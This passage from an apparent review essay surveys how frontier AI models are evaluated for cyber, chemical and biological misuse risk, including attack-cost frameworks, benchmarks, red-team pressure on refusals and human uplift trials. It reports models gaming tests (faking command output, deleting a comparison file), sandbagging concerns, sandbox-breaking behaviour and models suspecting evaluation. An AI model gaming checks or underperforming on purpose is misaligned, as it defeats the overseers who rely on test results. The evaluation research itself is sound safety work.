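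A capable model could also change the order of the stages or remove the need for one. Attackers need command and control largely because a person has to tell the intruding software what to do next. They would need less of it if the software could make those decisions itself. Even without AI, the kill chain poorly describes attacks by dishonest employees, who are already inside the network and can skip the early stages. The Frontier Model Forum sensibly recommends updating threat models regularly with new evidence about attacks, but such updates can arrive only after somebody has used the new method.

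### Google DeepMind's framework for cyber attacks

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) combines these ideas into a method for testing models at Google DeepMind. It argues that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is that stages of an attack that used to take a lot of time, money or skill will take far less. The paper compares its approach to measuring inflation, where statisticians track the price of a typical basket of goods. Evaluators could track how much time, money and skill a set of typical attacks takes as models improve.

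To choose attacks for the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyber attacks that Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. They also used records of major incidents and detailed breach reports from Mandiant, which Google owns. They selected seven types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI, including phishing, malware and attacks that use previously unknown software flaws.

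The data behind the figure of 12,000 have clear limits. Rodriguez and colleagues describe the source as an analysis of how known, well-organised hacking groups used Gemini, Google's own model. Google would not see groups it had failed to identify or people running other companies' models on their own computers. The figure also counts attempts, so it does not show how often AI made an attack succeed.

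To find the bottlenecks, the researchers next drew up an initial list from Mandiant's data and checked it with ten offensive security experts from Google. The experts considered thirteen damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including the Stuxnet sabotage of 2010 and the WannaCry ransomware of 2017. For each stage of an attack, they estimated the working days and money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000, and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

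| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they are probably averages over all thirteen attacks. Each share is the most a model could save an attacker at that stage. If a model made weaponisation free, the average attack would still cost about 64% of what it did before, compared with about 97% if it made installation free. Preparing the software and studying the target therefore look like the most important stages to test.

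The dollar figures are sensitive to individual cases. The $525,000 average for actions on objectives comes mostly from the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, and without it the average falls to $16,500. The 10% rule also sets a fairly low threshold for a bottleneck. An equal split across seven stages would give each about 14%, so a stage can cost less than average and still count as a bottleneck. Attacks had between two and three bottlenecks on average.

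More importantly, the experts estimated the cost of every stage for someone like themselves. A stage that takes a Google security expert two days would account for only a small share of the cost, even though it may stop a novice completely. The survey shows where skilled attackers spend their resources, which is useful for judging how a model might help them attack faster or more often. To find out which stage keeps unskilled people out, an evaluator would have to repeat the exercise with estimates for a novice. The Frontier Model Forum defines "bottleneck" more broadly, as the steps that present the greatest obstacles to malicious actors, which allows the bottleneck to differ from one actor to another.

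After locating the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues chose 50 challenges to test the skills involved and gave them to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The challenges came from the private library of the company Pattern Labs, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in its training data. In each challenge, the model could issue up to 30 commands to work its way through a computer system and find a piece of hidden text. It solved 11 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. The model often got the details of commands wrong, fell back on generic strategies or repeated small variations of an approach that had already failed.

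The model solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection, 30% on developing malware, about 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. These percentages would match counts of 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16, which add up to 11 of 50. If those were the counts, one more success at gathering information would have doubled that score, so the order of the two lowest scores means very little.

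Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could mainly help attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and that it could not give them breakthrough capabilities. That judgement dates from early 2025 and is no guide to current models. They also found that existing evaluations paid a lot of attention to exploiting vulnerabilities and often neglected reconnaissance, avoiding detection and keeping access to a system, and this finding has lasted better. In their own tests, the model did best at one of these neglected skills.

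It is harder to say how much the neglected skills matter. The researchers associate avoiding detection mainly with installation and with command and control, the two stages with the smallest average shares of resources in their survey. Eliminating the work in both stages would reduce the resources needed for the average attack by less than 10%. However, the survey measured the resources attackers use and left out the consequences they face if caught. An intruder who stays hidden for an extra month may also do far more damage with almost the same effort. Avoiding detection probably deserves more testing than its share of resources suggests, but the cost framework cannot show how much more.

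The case for testing reconnaissance comes from the survey, which found it expensive, and from Google's records, which show attackers already using AI for it. The model did poorly at reconnaissance, so an evaluator who looked only at the test scores would have given it low priority.

### How much to publish

A full attack tree with reliable cost estimates helps a reviewer look for missing branches, challenge the estimates and check whether the developer tested the right steps. It also shows an attacker the cheapest route and the step where outside help would save the most.

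Meta's framework publishes part of the tree, naming the outcomes, briefly describing each scenario and listing examples of the abilities involved. It leaves out the full details of the steps within each scenario while Meta works out how to balance transparency with security. Meta also promises to publish a report on its tests when it releases an advanced model, with redactions to protect trade secrets or where the law makes them appropriate. It says it will explain these redactions as far as it can without creating undue risk. This promise is useful because outsiders otherwise can't tell whether Meta left something out to protect the public, to protect itself, or because nobody analysed that step.

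Rodriguez and colleagues disclosed more, including the bottlenecks for most of their attack types, general ways in which AI might ease them, and the average costs by stage. They used challenges that were not public, but the reason they give is to keep the answers out of training data. Greater openness is easier to justify in cyber security, where many defenders can use the same information to fix their systems, than for a weapon that exploits something nobody can repair quickly, such as people's lack of immunity to a disease.

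Developers can also share sensitive details privately. The Frontier Model Forum describes forums where developers voluntarily disclose risks to one another, and partnerships with outside experts. For cyber threats, it also recommends trusted networks for sharing information about how attackers misuse models. It acknowledges that legal limits, privacy and commercial interests make such networks hard to build across companies, governments and countries. Private sharing also does little for the public, who have to rely on the developers' own account of what they discussed.

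With Schneier's attack trees, once somebody has analysed a component, other people can use the value at the top of its tree without seeing the branches. Schneier notes that this would suit a national security agency that wants to compartmentalise knowledge of attacks. A developer could similarly publish the overall result, such as that a model lowers a certain actor's cost from 80 to 40, and keep the steps private. But nobody can check the 40 without seeing the tree, so at least a few independent reviewers would need full access. The developer could publish their names and any disagreements with its estimates.

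## Turning a threat scenario into a test

An attack tree can show which steps of an attack are worth testing. To test one, an evaluator has to build a safe task that resembles it, run the model on that task, and produce a number that helps someone make a decision. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) describe how to do this in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, using an example from cyber security. They work at Pattern Labs, the company whose private challenges Google DeepMind used in its cyber tests. Their advice comes from practice, and they acknowledge that it still needs experimental validation.

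### From the decision to the score

Gekker and colleagues begin with the decision that the test will inform. In their example, a decision maker must decide whether to allow deployment of an AI system that might help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The decision maker is concerned only with one jurisdiction over the coming year, and experts will interpret the results for them. If that jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, the evaluators do not need a nuclear scenario.

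The evaluators then limit the threat model to insiders, meaning developers who work at the infrastructure they attack. Insiders can already program and know the site, so a model that helped with ordinary programming or with studying the target from outside would add little. The evaluators therefore test a harder step, moving from one computer on the internal network to more important ones while keeping the ability to run harmful code. The model reaches the threshold if it can do this and cause damage in 10% of attempts. The evaluators can run the test against the security products that infrastructure in the jurisdiction must use.

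Each of these choices makes the test easier to build and its result narrower. If a model fails, it has only failed to help one kind of employee with one step, in one place, against the current products. Someone summarising the result may shorten this to "the model can't attack critical infrastructure", but the test does not support that claim. Outsiders might gain a lot from help with reconnaissance, which the evaluators left out, and an insider whose own computer already controls the equipment doesn't need to move through the network.

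The proxy task, the safe task that stands in for the harmful one, loses more of the original meaning. Many cyber tests use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find hidden text, as in Google DeepMind's study. These are easy to mark, but a model can sometimes score well without the skill being tested. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that wrote out a command and its correct output without running the command, evidently because it had seen the challenge in training. In a debugging test that compared the model's output with a file, another system deleted the file, produced an empty answer and received a nearly perfect score. Some challenges test the wrong thing. One competition that evaluators have often reused includes a maze puzzle that has little to do with security.

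Fixing one problem with a test can cause another. Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model can discover flaws in software. If a flaw appears in the training data, the model may remember it, and if the flaw became public after training, the model may look it up. Cutting off internet access prevents the search, but real attackers have internet access. Evaluators can avoid both problems by writing new challenges and keeping them private, though this takes a lot of expert time.

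Proxies for biological and chemical weapons are further from the real task because evaluators do not want to publish dangerous knowledge in a test. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions from 2024, covers knowledge that is a step away from anything hazardous. Scale AI's *Introducing WMDP* explains that a model without this knowledge probably lacks much of the hazardous knowledge too, while a model that has it may still be unable to combine it into the steps needed to cause harm. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, which is a problem now that models have improved. The RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains came mostly in the difficult tasks thought to matter for real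 risks.

Scoring can hide how close a model came to succeeding. A model that completes 90% of a procedure but gets the last step wrong may score zero, the same as one that never started. If the concern is a model acting alone, only complete success counts. But a person with some skill might be able to finish the last step, so evaluators studying help for human attackers should also give credit for each part. Multiple-choice questions have a different flaw, since a lucky guess gets the same score as full understanding.

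Someone then has to make a decision based on the scores. Gekker and colleagues point out that success at 5% of the tasks may be dangerous under one threat model and harmless under another. They want evaluators to set the threshold while designing the test and define it clearly enough that experts can later apply it without dispute. Their figure of 10% also needs care. A model that succeeds in exactly 10% of attempts will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, so ten failures don't show that it is below the threshold. Evaluators would need 29 straight failures to bring that chance below 5%. An insider who could make ten independent attempts with such a model would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

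### Matching the test to the attacker's resources

These scores also depend on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to draw out a model's full ability. They can improve the prompts, give the model tools, let it try many times or train it further. The right amount of elicitation depends on the attacker's time, money and access.

Someone with a free weekend and an ordinary subscription will use the released product, with its safeguards, and ask perhaps a few dozen questions. Evaluators who used a specially trained model to represent this person would overstate the danger. A criminal group with several months and $1 million could write software that runs many copies of the model at once and keeps only the useful results, so a test of a few dozen questions would understate what the group could do. Anyone who has the model's weights can also train it further. Gekker and colleagues suggest limiting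 time or the number of attempts as one way to imitate attackers' constraints.

Beginners often get much less out of a model than evaluators do. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that models working alone on a set of biology tasks often did better than novices using them. This gap may not last, because one skilled user can publish a good method or build a tool that everyone else can copy. It therefore makes sense to run two tests. A test with effort matched to the actor's shows roughly what that actor would gain today, and a test with maximum effort gives some idea of what the same actor might gain later.

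Refusals make it hard to measure what a model can do at maximum effort, because they can look like inability. Developers therefore test versions with less safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes using such a version to see how well it could plan and run a simulated covert influence operation.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic looked for this in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, by having an AI model review a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a blog review of the company's findings, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that such a check relies on the model revealing its intentions in its written reasoning, and he doubted that developers could count on this for long.

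In 2025, OpenAI studied a much better-resourced attacker when deciding whether to release the weights of its model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al.) assumes attackers with machine learning expertise, relevant data and a large computing budget, who would train the model further to make it as dangerous as possible. The researchers did this themselves, training one version for biology, with access to a web browser, and another for cyber security, using capture-the-flag challenges.

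Even these versions did worse than o3, a model OpenAI had rated below its High capability level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly extended what was possible in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

This was a better test than testing the model as released, because a developer can't recall weights and some attackers will retrain them. Its conclusion still depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly. The comparison with other open models measures marginal risk, which is a problem because each release looks minor beside the last. The study also shows only what one team could do with 2025 methods, and attackers can apply later methods to the same weights.

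### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Extra attempts are the easiest attacker resource to quantify. The model mentioned earlier succeeds in 2% of its attempts, so the chance of at least one success in 50 independent tries is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A developer could honestly report either percentage for the same model. The chance of at least one success passes 50% at 35 tries and 95% at 149.

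Real attempts are rarely independent, because whatever made the first one fail often makes the next one fail too. Suppose the model succeeds in half its attempts against 4% of targets and never succeeds against the others. Its average success rate is still 2%, but an attacker with one particular target has only about a 4% chance, even after 50 attempts. An attacker who tries 50 different targets once each still has a 64% chance. Repetition helps a criminal looking for any company that will pay much more than it helps someone with a grudge against one company. Evaluators can tell whether the model has a 2% chance against every target or succeeds against only a few by running each task many times and reporting its success rate, since the average over all tasks can be the same in both cases.

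Attackers can also learn from failure, which raises their overall chance of success. If the first try has a 2% chance and each failure raises the next try's chance by one percentage point, ten tries give a 49% chance of at least one success, compared with 18% for ten independent tries at 2%.

An attacker may not get 50 tries at a live target. A failed break-in can set off an alarm, lock an account or prompt the defender to fix the weakness, and a failed experiment uses up materials that may be hard to replace. Suppose each try has a 2% chance of success and each failure has a 10% chance of ending the operation. The attacker's overall chance of success is then 0.02 ÷ (1 − 0.98 × 0.9), or about 17%, no matter how many tries they are willing to make. Some attackers can avoid this limit by practising on their own copy of the target's software, so that only the last attempt risks discovery. Before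 choosing a number of attempts, an evaluator should find out whether an attacker could rehearse the step in private.

### FUSE and DualChem

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) begins with an attacker who is scientifically literate but not an expert, can hold long conversations with a commercial model and has no laboratory. The researchers tested 12 commercial models, released over 41 months, on chemical and biological topics.

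They tested each model's knowledge with four-option questions and scored the answers using item response theory, a statistical method that accounts for each question's difficulty. An automated red-team agent then pressured the model over several turns, adapting to its replies, to see whether it would stop refusing. Finally, they graded how usable the model's open-ended answers were when it complied, and reported this grade together with how often it did not comply.

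Both the compliance rate and the severity score are necessary, because a single score would hide how the ranking of models depends on the number of times an attacker tries. In an invented example, model A complies with 10% of harmful requests and its answers score 80 for severity, while model B complies with 40% and its answers score 40. For a single request, the expected severity is 8 for A and 16 for B, so B looks worse. But someone who makes ten independent requests has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer from A and a 99% chance of getting one from B. The expected severity is then about 52 for A and 40 for B, so A looks worse.

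Models with similar knowledge differed widely in how well they resisted pressure. When the most resistant models did comply, their answers were no less usable than those of other models. Knowledge rose within every developer's family of models, while the severity of compliant answers stayed within an 8.6-point range. Jin and colleagues also found that some of the apparent resistance came from filters that silently dropped requests before the model replied.

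An AI model did the grading, and on a 100-point scale it scored resistance 23.8 points higher and harm 18.4 points higher than three human experts did. Its rankings were closer to theirs, with correlations of 0.78 for resistance and 0.63 for harm, so Jin and colleagues use the scores only to rank models. The correlation for harm is not very high, and models with similar harm scores could easily change places.

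FUSE counts resistance as part of a model's dangerous capability. This suits a regulator comparing products that people can buy today. But a developer could improve a model's profile by adding a filter, without changing what the model can do for anyone who gets past the filter or steals the weights. The framework also excludes physical work, so it can show that an answer is usable on paper but not that the attacker could carry it out.

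DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, has no comparable attacker. Scale AI developed it with the US institute behind the NIST guidance on misuse, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* gives the company's account. Scale tested roughly 30 models, and they were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at about 67%. The models usually answered even when they identified that a question might be dual-use. The researchers had expected them to answer more often when the benefit was high and the risk low, but found no such relationship.

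Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the company wanted to study how much a novice gains from a model. Measuring this requires a trial with human participants, because the model's accuracy has to be compared with how people perform without it. DualChem's main advantage is that Scale has kept the questions private, so a model with a high score is less likely to have memorized the answers. FUSE draws partly on existing benchmarks, so memorization is harder to rule out.

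Most questions of this kind are asked one at a time, a practice Anthropic criticised in a paper published on 13 November 2026. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that tests based on single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real use. In its example, a user presents a romance scam, little by little, as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question seems harmless, but the whole conversation suggests that the user wants to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends that a second AI model play the user and respond to each answer, and that the tested model fail if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. It also wants evaluators to count unnecessary refusals, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise look safest.

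Anthropic's results support testing whole conversations. In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model responded harmlessly to single prompts slightly less often than Claude Opus 5 did. In longer conversations, the newer model improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. A single average would have hidden these differences.

Failure rates in multi-turn tests are comparable only between conversations of similar length, because a model with a 1% chance of a bad answer on each turn will fail about 5% of five-turn conversations and 18% of twenty-turn ones. A simulated scammer may also behave unlike a real one. Single prompts remain useful for studying one factor at a time. *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to isolate the effect of a dangerous request's wording, but acknowledges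 that real failures often emerge over several turns.

### Safe because unable

The simplest reason to think a model is safe is that it can't do the harmful thing. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) builds on this reason to provide a template for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim. Its main claim is that a model lacks the capabilities that would pose an unacceptable cyber risk. To support it, a developer lists the ways the harm could happen, derives proxy tasks from each, specifies how to run the tests, and shows that the model's results are too poor to cause concern.

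This argument is attractive because it does not rely on safeguards or on users behaving well. If the tests included further training of the model, the argument holds even if somebody steals the weights. But it requires that the list include every serious pathway, that the proxy tasks be no harder than the real steps, and that the evaluators draw out at least as much ability as attackers would. If a model starts to pass the proxy tasks, the developer loses this evidence of safety, but passing does not show that the model is dangerous.

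In cyber security, a model can quickly go from almost always failing a long attack to sometimes completing it. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. If a model had an 80% chance of completing each step, it would finish about once in 1,300 attempts, and evaluators would probably see only failures. At 96% per step, it would finish about 27% of the time. In April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Developers can therefore no longer assume that a long attack is beyond their models. However, nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result does not show that the model could successfully attack a well-protected company.

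OpenAI went further in September 2026, when it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber security in its Preparedness Framework. After such a finding, a developer can't justify releasing the model by saying it lacks the dangerous capability, and has to argue that its safeguards and access limits are sufficient. Such findings also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*, published that November, already includes results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

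Developers' safety arguments for biological and chemical weapons still rely partly on models being unable to provide enough help. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it warned that it might soon be impossible to rule out that a model had reached the next capability threshold. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model but thought the company's process for making such judgements was breaking down.

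Anthropic now uses two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, explains both. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

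Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 later that month, largely by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly across the tests, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying for CB-2. The comparison is reasonable, but the uncertainty about Mythos 5.1 therefore also applies to Opus 5.5. The inability that Anthropic claims has also become much narrower. Anthropic accepts that Opus 5.5 could help with a known weapon, and claims only that the model's failures limit how well it can substitute for scarce experts.

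Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Its system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, again places the model below CB-2. In one exercise, participants used the model on research scenarios, one of them involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often overestimated how original its ideas were. The feasibility scores suggest that the model is still well short of the threshold, even though the time saved, taken alone, would suggest rapid progress towards it.

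These results also depend on the assumption that the model was trying. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Such suspicion makes a poor result somewhat weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability, though it is not evidence of sandbagging.

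Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but he wants to know what score would have changed the decision. Gekker and colleagues think evaluators should settle that question before testing begins. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists an update to the threshold, which covers novel biological and chemical weapons, among the changes to its policy. Unless Anthropic specifies in advance which results would mean that a model has reached CB-2, outsiders will find it hard to check its judgement about the next model.

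## Measuring how much a model helps a person

Researchers use *uplift trials* to measure how much a model helps the person using it, because the model's test scores do not show this. They recruit participants, let some of them use a model, and give everyone the same task. If the researchers assign the model at random, the groups should differ in talent, patience and experience only by chance, so the difference between their results estimates how much the model helped. If participants chose for themselves, the most motivated might all pick the model, and they would probably have done better anyway.

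*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, treats these trials as increasingly important, partly because models score near the maximum on many question sets. But the results are easy to misread. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word doesn't specify a study's design or the quantity it estimates. A claim of "fourfold uplift" is hard to interpret without knowing what increased, for whom, and compared with what.

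### What the comparison group may use

A trial's baseline is the set of tools the comparison group may use, and it determines what the trial can show about marginal risk. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues for comparing a model with the most easily accessible alternative, which it takes to be the internet. A developer that instead compared its new model with an older one would probably find a much smaller difference, and that result couldn't be compared with one from a trial that used the internet as the baseline. Zhang notes that a shared baseline is often difficult to establish.

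Studies that compare a model with the internet need to define what "the internet" includes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. Its comparison group could use search engines, YouTube, online textbooks and scientific databases, and could read discussion forums but not post questions. The researchers blocked email, messaging and every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries that appear above search results.

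Few people now search the internet without AI. Using internet access without AI as the baseline is a good way to find out whether AI in general has made a task easier, but it can't show what another model adds for people who already use AI models.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques and randomly assigned 77 to the model group and 76 to the internet group. The model group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety classifiers. Everyone took a four-hour course on using such models before being assigned to a group.

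The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The materials were harmless. The participants received no protocol, had to choose their own supplies, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

The preregistered main measure was completion of all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

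Other measures favoured the model group. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%. That difference was significant, but the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the higher chance of a false positive. They also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

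Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that the effect is positive at about 86%. This analysis was not part of the original plan, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It still suggests that mid-2025 models did not triple a novice's chance of completing a typical task.

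The models gave usable instructions for cell culture but often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and reagents for cloning. People with models requested their first materials sooner than the internet group but were about as likely to request the right ones. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge (practical skill that is hard to put into words) was not the only thing holding novices back. It was probably one obstacle, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

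### Two studies of written work

Studies of work on paper or on a computer have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. It reported that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

That figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they rise faster than the chance itself. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, about 3.4 times as high. This is still a large improvement, but people with models got most answers wrong.

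The design was also weaker than that of the laboratory trial. Ten participants answered all the multiple-choice and short written questions, alternating in a fixed order between working with models and without them. The researchers randomly assigned only the other 47, who typically did one longer coding or planning task each. Most of the people answering written questions earned an hourly wage with no reward for correct answers. The researchers thought this protected against cheating, but it also gave people without a model little reason to keep searching, which may have widened the gap.

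One task, a long virology problem, showed no benefit from the models. The internet group averaged 58% and the model group 53%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help, so this result is less reliable than the others. Still, it suggests that giving the comparison group one well-chosen document can remove much of a model's advantage.

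The third result comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Non-experts wrote protocols, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who used only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute does not give the success rates, which determine what this ratio means in practice. If 1% of the internet group succeeded, about 4.5% of the model group did. If 10% of the internet group succeeded, 34% of the model group did, and if half succeeded, 82% did.

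### Why the results differ

The most important difference is that the written studies don't test laboratory work, where a person with good instructions may still contaminate the cells. CSIS observes that the institute's result is evidence about writing a protocol, not about producing anything.

This can't be the whole explanation. If a usable protocol is necessary and a model makes novices three times as likely to have one, about three times as many should finish, however hard the laboratory work is. The time available probably explains some of the gap. In an invented example, 20% of people can find a usable protocol in a day using the internet, and 60% can with a model. After eight weeks of searching and repeated attempts, the figures are 80% and 95%. If one in twelve people with a usable protocol can carry it out, 6.7% of the internet group and 7.9% of the model group will finish. The model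 triples the share of people who find a protocol on the first day but raises the share who finish by less than a fifth. Both kinds of study could therefore be right, and a model may save an attacker more time than the final success rates reveal.

Mistakes also matter more in a laboratory. A confident error that would lose a mark on a written test can waste a week in cell culture. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, people using models were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were completely certain.

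The participants also differed, but it is hard to say which way this pushed the results. About half of those in the laboratory trial studied biological sciences, while the ten people who did most of the written questions had backgrounds such as English and philosophy. Biology students may need a model less, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests they may also use it better because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

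The age of the models explains little of the difference between the laboratory trial and the 57-person study, because both used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Age matters more when comparing similar tasks across several years. A 2023 experiment found no significant difference between attack plans people wrote with models and those they wrote with only the internet. In 2025, Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made fewer critical errors. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials of this kind, lists the uplift as 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4. Some of the change since 2023 may come from Anthropic removing the model's safeguards for the trial.

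The laboratory result could therefore go out of date quite quickly. Better models are likely to correct bad advice about reagents, but unlikely to correct clumsy handling of cells. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

### What a trial of this size can detect

A trial with few successes can easily miss a real effect, but news reports often shorten "no significant difference" to "no difference". For example, if models had truly doubled the completion rate in the laboratory trial, from 6.6% to 13.2%, we would expect about 5 completions in the internet group and about 10 in the model group.

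With 5 completions in the internet group, the model group would need at least 13 for the researchers' statistical test to find a significant difference. A group that averages 10 will reach 13 only about 21% of the time. The internet group's count also varies randomly, and allowing for this raises the chance of detecting the doubling to a little under 30%. Hong and colleagues put the chance at about 36% for a doubling of the odds, even though that is a slightly smaller effect, so the figure depends somewhat on the method of calculation. For a tripling of the odds, they give 73%.

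They had planned for much higher success rates. The table shows roughly how many people each group would need for a 90% chance of detecting the effect, using a test that looks only for a benefit.

| Assumption | Success with internet only | Success with models | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 75 |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 115 |
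| Observed internet rate, doubled by models | 6.6% | 13.2% | 350 |

A task can also be too easy. In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, which left the model little room to help. A trial is most informative when the comparison group has a fair share of both successes and failures. Cell culture was the only one of the three core tasks in the laboratory trial that met this condition, and it also showed the clearest sign of a benefit.

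*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a ten-person pilot, concludes that researchers should stop pursuing statistical power in these studies. It recommends describing in detail how people's behaviour changes when they use AI, on the grounds that regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Such description is valuable. In the larger trial, participants' conversations revealed the bad advice about cloning, which completion rates alone could not have shown. But developers do face a yes-or-no decision each time they release a model, and with five people in a group, nobody can tell whether better results came from the model or from chance. Researchers would do better to record the details and also either recruit enough people or choose outcomes that more of them will reach.

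### Whether students can stand in for attackers

Most participants in the laboratory trial were undergraduates paid an hourly wage and a bonus. They could not study the subject at home, ask a friend or continue after eight weeks. Some barely used the models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture to a model. Someone intent on causing harm might spend a year on the project, learn to question the models properly and recruit somebody with laboratory experience. On this view, the trial gives very little evidence about how much a model would help such a person.

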